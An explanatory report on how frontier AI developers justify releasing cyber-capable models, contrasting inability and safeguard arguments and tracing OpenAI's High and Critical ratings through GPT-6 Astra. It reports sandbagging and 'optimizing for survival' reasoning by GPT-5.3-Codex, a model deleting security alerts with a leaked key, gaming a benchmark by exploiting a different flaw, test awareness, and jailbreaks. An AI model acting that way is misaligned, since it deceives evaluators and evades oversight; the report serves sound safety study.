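# From cyber inability arguments to misuse-safeguard arguments for frontier AI models

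## What are the two arguments, and when does each apply?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and by 2026 some could find unknown weaknesses in well-defended software and work out how to exploit them. A developer that wants to release such a model needs a reason to believe that criminals or hostile states will not do serious damage with it. Developers have mostly offered one of two arguments. The inability argument is that the model is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause serious harm, even without safeguards. The safeguard argument is that the model may be capable of serious harm but is safe to release because safeguards keep misuse acceptably rare or ineffective.

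Until late 2025, developers relied mainly on inability arguments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, states that even the company's most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. The company expected that to change soon. Seventeen months later it released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for that model reported cyber capabilities far too advanced for an inability argument to hold.

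### Safety cases

Both arguments are types of what engineers call a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an organised argument, built to stand up to challenge, that a particular system is "acceptably safe" to release for use in a particular setting. Safety cases have long been used outside AI. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, lists civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, rail and healthcare among the industries that use them in its summary *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. An "acceptably safe" system can still carry some risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk the benefits are worth.

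Safety cases often separate claims, arguments and evidence. The claim "This model cannot help an amateur break into a power company" is far too broad to test, so the writer splits it into narrower claims until each can be supported by concrete evidence, such as a test score or an expert's judgement. The argument explains why the narrower claims support the broad one. In AI, this reasoning is often the weak part, because it uses test scores to predict what strangers will manage to do in the real world.

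More fundamentally, AI fits the form badly because a classical safety case concerns a machine built to a specification, with failure modes that engineers can list in advance, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Developers discover what an AI model can do after they have trained it, and its behaviour changes with the wording of a request or the tools around it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Most of the documents developers use to justify a release are therefore looser than a real safety case, though a reader can still identify the claims and check what supports them.

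### Attack, defence and testing

An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw, for instance to run commands on someone else's computer. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. Most knowledge about exploits and flaws is dual use, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers. A maintainer has to find a flaw in order to fix it, and often needs a working exploit to confirm that the flaw is real. Attackers also need to find flaws and build working exploits. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, pairs the help AI gives in finding and fixing vulnerabilities with the help it can give to people who exploit them or steal credentials. This dual use makes safeguards hard to design, because a request for an exploit may read the same whoever sends it, and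 a model that refused all such requests would also deny help to defenders.

Testers measure cyber skill mostly with capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles that a person or model solves by breaking into a test system and retrieving a hidden string. These are easy to grade because the solver either retrieves the string or doesn't. A cyber range is an emulated computer network where testers can try a multi-step attack instead of a single puzzle.

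Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do, since a poor test can make a strong model look weak. It can include careful prompting, tools, further training on the task, and a scaffold, which is software that lets the model plan, act and try again. Testers must also remove refusals, because a model's refusal to write an exploit doesn't show whether it could write one. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best scaffolds available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model may do in the world. Outside testing, attackers use jailbreaks, which are methods of getting help that the model's safeguards should have withheld.

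### The inability argument

In outline, with X standing for some dangerous ability:

1. To cause severe harm with the model's help, an attacker would need the model to do X.
2. Tested without safeguards and with good elicitation, the model cannot do X.
3. So releasing the model adds little risk of severe harm, whoever uses it.

If the second premise holds, the developer doesn't need to know anything about its users, and a jailbreak gains an attacker nothing of consequence. But the premise is hard to establish because it claims that the model can't do something. A single success would disprove it, while any number of failures could mean that the testers used the wrong approach.

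*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a full inability argument for cyberattacks. The template supports the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk in three steps. First, the developer lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's running example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Second, the developer picks proxy tasks for the dangerous ability, here two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, one for discovering flaws and one for exploiting them. Third, the developer tests whether the model raises the non-expert to the next skill tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Only the easiest risk models need testing, on the reasoning that an AI model that fails at those will fail at harder ones. The paper distinguishes inability arguments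 from two other kinds. In a control argument, the system cannot cause the harm given the safeguards around it. In a trustworthiness argument, it could cause the harm but will reliably choose not to.

The template also lists ways it could fail, called defeaters. Developers have a commercial incentive to choose tasks that their model does badly on. A hostile state may hold private data on software flaws, and could train a model on it to get more out of the model than any tester did. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, though in 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Testing only the easiest cases looks fragile too, since it assumes that models find tasks difficult in roughly the same order as people do. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for wholly new kinds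 of attack even a textbook inability argument relies on the developer to monitor the model after release and be ready to take it offline.

### The safeguard argument

The rival argument starts by giving up the premise that did the work above:

1. The model may be able to do X.
2. An attacker who wants X has to get it past the safeguards.
3. Few attackers will, and developers will stop most of the rest before they reach severe harm.
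4. So the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, is acceptable.

OpenAI sketches three claims that could support the third step: the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, monitoring catches users who get through, and the people who receive access are not the ones who would cause severe harm. In the terms of Goemans and colleagues, this is a hybrid. Monitors and account bans are controls placed around the model, while relying on trained refusal, a disposition of the model itself, is closer to a trustworthiness argument. The complication is that the user is trying to talk the model out of refusing.

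The inability argument concerns a single model, and a developer can in principle settle it in a laboratory before release. The safeguard argument depends partly on how many people will try to misuse the model, how hard they will try, and whether they will share what works.

### A simple formula

The expected harm that a model adds over some period, say a year, is roughly

expected harm = N × p × Δ × S

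where

- N is the number of attempts, meaning attacks in which somebody seeks the model's help;
- p is the chance that the attacker gets the help;
- Δ is the added chance that the attack succeeds because of it, so if 1% of such attacks succeed without the model and 3% with it, Δ is 0.02;
- S is the severity, the average damage done by an attack that succeeds.

A developer who argues from inability sets p to 1, which assumes that everyone who asks gets the model's full help, and claims that Δ is close to zero. A developer who argues from safeguards concedes that Δ may be large and tries to lower p and N instead. Refusals and monitors lower p, while identity checks and bans mostly lower N.

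In an invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts on hospital networks each year and would like a model's help with each one. Each success costs a hospital $10 million. Without a model, 1% of the attempts succeed. A weak model raises the success rate to 1.1%, and a strong one raises it to 21%. The strong model's developer can add safeguards that deter 600 of the 1,000 would-be users and block 95% of the others.

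| Case | N | p | Δ | S | Expected added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no safeguards | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Strong model, no safeguards | 1,000 | 1 | 0.2 | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Strong model, safeguards | 400 | 0.05 | 0.2 | $10 million | $40 million |

The safeguards remove 98% of the added harm, but the strong model is still four times as harmful as the weak one. The developer would have to reduce p from 5% to 1.25% to make the two equally harmful.

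The two arguments also fail in different ways. If the testers of the weak model elicited its capabilities poorly and the true Δ is 0.05, the added harm is $500 million, fifty times the estimate, with no safeguard to reduce it. For the strong model, someone might publish a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that gets prohibited help across many different requests. If that raises p to 0.5, harm occurs at a rate of $400 million a year until the developer fixes the vulnerability. The average hides the fact that attackers do not fail independently, since one person's discovery can raise p for everyone at once.

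The formula is approximate. Attackers differ, so a careful version would calculate the product for each kind of attacker and add the results. The factors also interact, because a capable model makes attacks cheaper and so may raise N as well as Δ. Goemans and colleagues leave this gap in their template to later research. Δ also depends on what alternatives attackers have. If a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, an attacker loses little by being refused. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards in that situation, under conditions that include saying so publicly and staying more protective than the rival.

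The formula's main limitation is that nobody has good numbers to put into it. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative standard, "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they judged that nobody could yet reliably evaluate a quantitative one and that a figure would suggest more rigour than the field had. The formula is more useful for sorting evidence. A capture-the-flag score is evidence about Δ and a jailbreak test is evidence about p, and a good result on one does not make up for not knowing the other.

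### High and Critical

A developer still has to decide when to stop relying on Δ. OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which it ties to "severe harm". Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Either is far more harm than the invented hospital attacks cause.

A model has High cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole attacks, from start to finish, on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the work of finding flaws that matter in real operations and exploiting them. A hardened target is one whose owners have worked to secure it. The worry at this level is mostly that there will be more of the kinds of attacks that already happen.

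A model reaches Critical if, when equipped with tools, it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws without human help and turn them into "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across a wide range of well-defended critical systems in real use. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. The worry is that such a model could enable attacks without clear precedent, including a catastrophe caused by one person or group hacking military or industrial systems.

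The consequences differ mainly in timing. Before deploying a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it requires suitable security during development. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet determined what safeguards would be sufficient for Critical, and it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had.

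OpenAI has continued to use these definitions. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published that September, applies both Critical conditions in the same words, although OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators in California and the European Union, repeats the definitions almost unchanged as Tiers 2 and 3, but sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

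These definitions are not precise. In the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the High threshold "pretty vague" and objected to its stress on automation, because a model might make human attackers far more effective well before it could replace them. That seems right, since Δ in the formula can be large even when a person still carries out the attack. The phrase "removes existing bottlenecks" could perhaps cover such a model, but that depends heavily on how the reader interprets it. The same critic found it very unclear what level of assurance from misuse safeguards would suffice, and the phrase "sufficiently minimize" does not specify one.

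### Where one argument gives way to the other

A developer can rely on an inability argument while its model is below the High threshold, but needs safeguards once the model reaches it. Developers can't observe directly whether a model has reached the threshold, so they have to judge from test scores, and many tests provide evidence in only one direction. OpenAI explains that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. A high score on such a test leaves the developer unable to say with confidence whether the model has reached the threshold.

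OpenAI treats a model as having crossed the threshold once it can no longer rule the capability out. It applied this reasoning to Astra in August 2026, tightening controls before it had concluded that the model was Critical (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The AI Security Institute had already made the general case for such caution when it introduced the 2024 template. It argued that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach a threshold, because doubts about whether the tests resemble real attacks, or whether the threshold is in the right place, matter more the closer the model gets. The inability argument therefore usually stops applying before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous.

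The safeguard argument also depends on how the model is released, because it requires that users access the model through the developer. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run an unmonitored copy and can try to train the refusals away. It is then hard to keep p much below 1 against a competent attacker, so most of the case has to rest on Δ.

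A developer that moves to the newer argument still needs parts of the older one. The AI Security Institute expects safeguard arguments to keep relying on some claims about inability, for example that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally, of its own accord. Under OpenAI's two thresholds, a company that releases a High model with safeguards designed for High is also claiming that the model falls short of Critical, and its evidence is again tests that the model did not pass.

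## How did OpenAI go from ruling out High capability to confirming Critical?

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for long programming tasks, and judged that its cyber capability was below High. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but acknowledged that it wasn't certain the model had reached that level. In September it announced that Astra was Critical. The main public record of each decision is a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. The cards show which results influenced OpenAI's decisions, but they omit some of the numbers an outsider would need to check its reasoning.

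### Three skills and three tests

To work out which skills a High model would need, OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that all of them required the same three skills: discovering advanced exploits that work in practice, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI does not name the incidents or say how many there were.

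OpenAI then chose a test for each skill. For discovering exploits, it used professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, each of which requires at least two linked exploitation steps. The model gets a Linux machine with common attack tools and makes 16 attempts at each challenge. OpenAI scores it by pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

To measure consistency, OpenAI used CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real vulnerabilities in web applications. It ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble porting the rest. The model has to find each flaw by probing the application from outside, without the source code or a description of the flaw. The score is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. OpenAI's experts considered the flaws fairly straightforward.

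OpenAI used its own cyber range to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack. The model receives an abstract goal and has to plan a route through an emulated network, exploiting and linking the kinds of weaknesses common in real networks. It makes 16 attempts at each scenario and passes if at least one succeeds.

The capture-the-flag and range scores mostly reflect the best the model can do, because a model that solves a challenge one time in five has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in twelve attempts. On CVE-Bench, by contrast, every failed attempt lowers the score.

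### Why one failed test was enough

OpenAI considered all three tests easier than real attacks. Capture-the-flag challenges follow attack paths scripted in advance. Web-application flaws are less relevant to real operations than operating-system flaws. The range had no defenders to notice and respond to an intrusion, and its networks lacked the clutter that builds up in real ones. Excelling on all three was therefore "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

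Under that rule, a High model would have to pass every test, so a model that misses one threshold is below High, and the developer has its inability argument. A model that passes all three may or may not be High, so the developer can no longer rule the capability out. OpenAI later called these pass marks canary thresholds.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max missed the threshold on both capture the flag and CVE-Bench, though OpenAI called both performances strong. On the cyber range, it passed six of the eight scenarios for which OpenAI gave a result, and part of a seventh. It failed outright only in the scenario OpenAI considered the most sophisticated, which required controlling a machine over an unreliable connection and then gaining higher privileges on it. GPT-5, released three months earlier, had failed all four scenarios for which the card gives a GPT-5 result. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal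 body that reviews this evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not meet the criteria for High.

The argument holds if all three skills are necessary, but it is doubtful that consistency is. OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are incompatible with cyber operations at scale. That seems right for an intruder inside a monitored network, where one clumsy command can set off an alarm. It seems much weaker for someone hunting for flaws in a copy of the software on their own computer, where a failed attempt uses some computing time and nobody sees it. Under OpenAI's definition, automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities is enough for High, even without any intrusion, so a model that failed CVE-Bench's consistency test might still have been dangerous in this way.

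The Safety Advisory Group may have had a similar worry. It recommended harder tests and asked the company to explore whether to evaluate cyber harm through avenues other than the two in the framework.

### An outside test without the model's main improvement

OpenAI also had evidence from Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models. On Irregular's own set of offensive challenges, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of 18 easy ones, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1, so the newer model scored slightly lower. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker, and that nothing in the results suggested it could do either of the things that define High. The first conclusion is useful because it concerns Δ, the added chance of success for a human attacker, while OpenAI's definition of High focuses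 mostly on automation.

Irregular's elicitation was incomplete, however. OpenAI had trained the model in compaction, which lets it keep working coherently after it fills its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI credited compaction with much of the model's improvement over GPT-5 on the company's own tests, which allowed up to ten context windows. Irregular had software that supported compaction but too little time to experiment with it. When it found the new model no better than GPT-5, it had therefore tested the model largely without compaction.

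The next month's results suggest how much this may have mattered. Irregular tested the following model, GPT-5.2-Codex, with automatic compaction switched on. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports average success rates of 79% on simulated network attacks and 80% on vulnerability research, compared with 37% and 41% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The rates roughly doubled even though Irregular had dropped the easy challenges, which should have made the set harder. Some of the gain must be due to the model, but OpenAI saw only an "incremental improvement" between the two models on CVE-Bench. Better elicitation probably accounts for a good part of the rest, unless Irregular also changed the challenges in some way that OpenAI didn't mention.

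OpenAI's November decision did not depend on Irregular's result, because OpenAI's own tests used compaction and the results still fell below two thresholds. Irregular's result looked like independent confirmation but was weaker evidence than it seemed. The Safety Advisory Group recommended, among other things, ensuring that third parties sufficiently elicit the models' capabilities.

### December 2025: planning for High

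In November OpenAI predicted that its models would cross the High threshold in the near future. In December it said it would plan for every new model as if it could be High, so that safeguards would be ready before test results made them necessary. It did not change its rule for rating models.

OpenAI applied that rule a few days later, on 18 December, and rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High. By then the inability argument had little support. The model had the best capture-the-flag results of any OpenAI model so far, and OpenAI no longer reported a shortfall on that test. On the range it passed 8 of 11 scenarios, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The only shortfall OpenAI spelled out was in consistency on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of fairly straightforward web flaws. The published case that the model could not do serious harm now relied mostly on that benchmark.

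### February 2026: High because OpenAI could not rule it out

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but was treating it as High as a precaution. Under the November rule, passing every test was "not sufficient" to establish High capability, so OpenAI could have argued that the model was still below High.

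The results behind the decision are less dramatic than the change of label. The table compares GPT-5.3-Codex with its predecessors, including GPT-5.2 Thinking, a GPT-5.2 model without the coding specialisation of GPT-5.2-Codex. A dash means the card's text gives no figure.

| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | – | – | 87% | 90% |
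| Cyber range, 11 older scenarios | 9 passed | 7 passed | 8 passed | 10 passed |
| Cyber range, 4 new scenarios | 0 passed | not run | 0 passed | 2 passed |
| Cyber range, combined pass rate | 60% | 47% | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular, network attacks | – | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, vulnerability research | – | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular, evasion | – | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on capture the flag and scored 90% on CVE-Bench, up from 87%. CVE-Bench has 34 challenges with three attempts at each, or 102 attempts per model, so the gain amounts to about three more successes. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be around four and a half percentage points, so chance alone could easily have produced the gain.

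The text of the card gives no numeric threshold for any of the tests. GPT-5.2-Codex missed the CVE-Bench threshold and GPT-5.3-Codex cleared it, so if OpenAI changed neither the threshold nor the older model's score in between, the threshold lies above 87% and no higher than 90%. About three successful attempts therefore separated a model that lacked the consistency for High from one that had it. Any threshold will produce close calls like this, but when it is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the company set it before seeing the scores.

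The gain is clearer on the cyber range, where GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. This comparison slightly overstates the progress, because GPT-5.2-Codex had done worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On the eleven older scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed only one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had judged below High three months earlier.

OpenAI writes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve the Leaked Token scenario, but its table lists GPT-5.2-Codex instead. The table must be right, because the stated pass rates add up only that way and the December card also names GPT-5.2-Codex as the first model to solve the scenario. GPT-5.2-Codex solved it by a route OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI then closed that route, so GPT-5.3-Codex's failure on the scenario does not mean it was a worse model.

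How GPT-5.3-Codex passed is more persuasive than how many scenarios it passed. In one of the new scenarios, it had to realise that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functioned and then exploit the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers supplied the memory addresses the exploit needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without help. It was also the first model that could reliably work over the unstable connection that had stopped GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both results are evidence of whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which capture-the-flag puzzles barely test.

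The pass-or-fail scores may understate what the model could do. In a scenario about avoiding detection, the model set off too many alarms and lost access to the flag. It then found a key that someone had left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and took the flag. OpenAI treated the exposed key as an oversight in its test, patched it, and recorded a failure when the model could not succeed again. That is reasonable if the aim is to test a particular skill, but real networks also contain stray keys, and OpenAI conceded that the method was realistic.

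In Irregular's tests, however, GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than GPT-5.2 Thinking on network attacks and vulnerability research, and about the same on evasion (getting past detection and defensive controls). The set-ups differed, and the scores seem sensitive to that. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 79% on network attacks in December but 68% when Irregular ran it again for the February comparison. Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks in which the model has to respect constraints and recover when something goes wrong, and it solved none of the challenges.

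OpenAI did not use the model's February score of zero on whole attacks to argue that it lacked High capability, though a developer could have argued that High-level harm requires whole attacks and that this test was the more realistic one. Such evidence of inability deserves little weight once a model has passed the easier tests. The testers also may not have seen the model's best performance, because Irregular found that it often gave up or asked for hints against instructions and had to be set going again. Seven months later, GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of the benchmark's ten challenges and Astra solved nine, so an argument based on the February score would have failed within months.

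Also in February, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo did not report such sandbagging in cyber tests, but the finding is still relevant to them because every inability argument assumes that the model tried to pass the tests it failed.

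### August 2026: the same step, one level up

OpenAI kept rating its general models High through the spring and summer, up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal results and expert assessments. It published no scores.

The reasoning matched February's, with Critical in place of High. But on 1 September OpenAI went further, stating that it had gathered more evidence and now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. That claim needs evidence that the model has succeeded at what the threshold describes, whereas "cannot rule out" means only that the tests were too limited to exclude the capability.

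The old tests could not supply that evidence. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, OpenAI explains that it retired capture the flag and CVE-Bench because both were saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to distinguish between them. The cyber range is also missing from the list of automated tests. The benchmark that had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High in December was no longer useful by the following September.

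### New benchmarks and the problem of memory

The replacements focus on writing exploits for complex, well-maintained software. ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards credit for each stage the model reaches on the way to running its own code. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

OpenAI distrusted the score because the flaws were public, so the benchmark may have been contaminated, meaning that its answers, or something close to them, were in the model's training data. In one example OpenAI gives, Astra received the description and patch for a V8 flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, and used that one to run code. Astra received full marks, although the test was meant to measure whether it could exploit the flaw it was given.

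OpenAI responded by building a version of the benchmark with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded in running its own code 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model of the same generation. Astra's drop from 100% can't be attributed to contamination alone, because the older benchmark gives partial credit and counts the best of five attempts. Still, 31.5% is probably the better indication of how often Astra could exploit a flaw it had not seen before.

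During this test, Astra also found and exploited two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for. It probably hadn't memorized them, since the maintainers did not know of the flaws. Because the Critical rating is about finding unknown flaws, these two discoveries are arguably better evidence for it than a perfect score on known ones.

Other benchmarks guard against shortcuts in different ways. SRE-Bench uses privately written programs that could not have been in the training data, and the model must work out what they do without seeing the source code. ExploitGym supplies 869 known flaws, and an AI judge checks that each exploit used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran ExploitGym offline, after agents taking the same test had compromised another company's systems. Astra scored 42.4% on it, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI's Sandbox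 Bench has 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software in the company's internal systems, and all but one of the flaws in them were zero-days.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Luna (High) | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, older flaws | – | 43.4% | 81.7% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 flaws | – | 0% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro, finding flaws in JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 34.2% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
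| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 11.6% | 22.1% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | 68.7% | – | – | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

Astra leads on every row, but by widely varying margins. On SEC-bench Pro it is only about six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, while on Sandbox Bench it succeeds ten times as often. The exploitation gaps are widest on new flaws, roughly as expected if scores on older benchmarks reflect memory as well as skill.

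The card gives no threshold on these scores that separates High from Critical, although it gives a numeric threshold for each biology test and explains where it came from. OpenAI reached its conclusion by weighing the evidence as a whole, and a pair of tests on real targets seems to have counted most.

### Two tests on real software

OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened versions of a widely used browser and an operating system's kernel, or core. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. This restriction matters because the Critical definition requires a model to work without human intervention, whereas in most AI-assisted security research a person still chooses the direction.

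In the browser test, Astra first fully compromised the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt its work to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and withheld the product names.

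Experts at OpenAI chose the targets, ran the tests and judged the outcomes, and outsiders cannot repeat the work. But the evidence differs in kind from a benchmark score, because nobody had planted a flaw, Astra had no answer to remember, and the exploits either worked or didn't. The two results are close to decisive for the narrow claim that Astra could break at least some hardened software by itself.

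### Does Irregular's result fit the Critical label?

Irregular tested a broader sample with its FrontierCyber suite, which sets security objectives on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found zero-days in widely deployed products, including a database system on which it could run arbitrary commands. Irregular judged that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite.

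Some of the successes also depended on the test setup. For example, Astra ran its own code through the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had disabled the sandbox that normally contains such code. A real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

The zero-day condition for Critical requires working exploits across "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts saw success on two hardened targets, while Irregular saw none on fully hardened ones. Irregular's result does not disprove OpenAI's. The testers may have meant different things by "hardened", and their set-ups differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access, while Irregular tested without public internet access.

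Irregular's evidence counts for more on the question of breadth. The definition requires "many" targets, and two are not enough. OpenAI could add the ten successes on Sandbox Bench and the zero-days that Irregular found, but these were in software that was not fully hardened or in components that normally sit behind further layers of protection. Read strictly, the published evidence in September fell somewhat short of the definition.

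The other condition for Critical is that a model can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. Astra solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in carrying out whole attacks, though Irregular did not describe the strategies as novel. In Irregular's smaller, self-contained challenges, Astra reached 100% on network attacks and on vulnerability research, but only 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 53% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Irregular may have changed the challenges in between, but these figures show no sign that the models were getting better at staying hidden, a skill an attacker needs to cross a well-defended network.

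Even so, Critical seems a better label than High. To rate Astra High, OpenAI would have had to claim that the model could not do what its own experts had just watched it do twice, and rest that claim on the word "many". OpenAI may have had a motive to exaggerate, because a frightening label advertises a powerful product. But the label also led it to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

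Later evidence has strengthened the case. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a cyber range that emulates a security-reviewed company network with no planted way in. Both models solved it with their cyber safeguards disabled.

Irregular's results on FrontierCyber, whose challenges it sorts by predicted difficulty, also bear on inability arguments generally. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, succeeded on 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. Because it did no better on Easy challenges than on Hard ones, its results give little support to the shortcut in Goemans and colleagues' template, which tests only the easiest risk models. Astra succeeded on 63%, 30% and 39%. Its results fit the predicted order better, since it did best on Easy challenges by a wide margin, though it did worse on Medium than on Hard. Only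 the Elite category, which has seven challenges, was harder than the rest for both models.

### The models after Astra

OpenAI still made inability arguments for some models. On 22 September it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card, and rated both High but below Critical. It based these ratings on its automated tests, in which GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did worse. Contamination helps this argument, because if memorized answers inflate the scores, a model that still scores low is probably no stronger than it looks. However, the appendix reports no expert-led test of either model on real targets, the kind of test that produced the most convincing evidence of Astra's abilities. The conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI searched less thoroughly for signs of Critical capability in these models than in Astra.

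The inability argument did not last long for the Sol line. On 5 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist security model, and rated it Critical, up from High for its predecessor (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026). On 17 November, eight weeks after rating GPT-6 Sol below Critical, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the determination that both models meet the Critical threshold.

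Mowshowitz also notes from the same card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. This barely weakens a Critical rating, since a model cannot fake a working exploit by guessing that it is in a test. It would matter if OpenAI wanted to rate a future model below Critical, because a model that recognises a test may be better able to fail it on purpose.

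OpenAI's framework has no cyber threshold above Critical. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI can no longer argue that the model falls short of the next threshold, so it has to justify release almost entirely by its safeguards.

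## Did Anthropic and Google reason the same way?

OpenAI's framework had committed it in advance to requiring safeguards once it could no longer rule out High or Critical capability. Anthropic had no such rule for cyberattacks, but it chose to withhold its most capable model from the public in April 2026, and in June it used a safeguard argument to justify releasing a successor. Google DeepMind was still making an inability argument in late 2025, although its tests had already triggered a warning.

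### The threshold Anthropic never set

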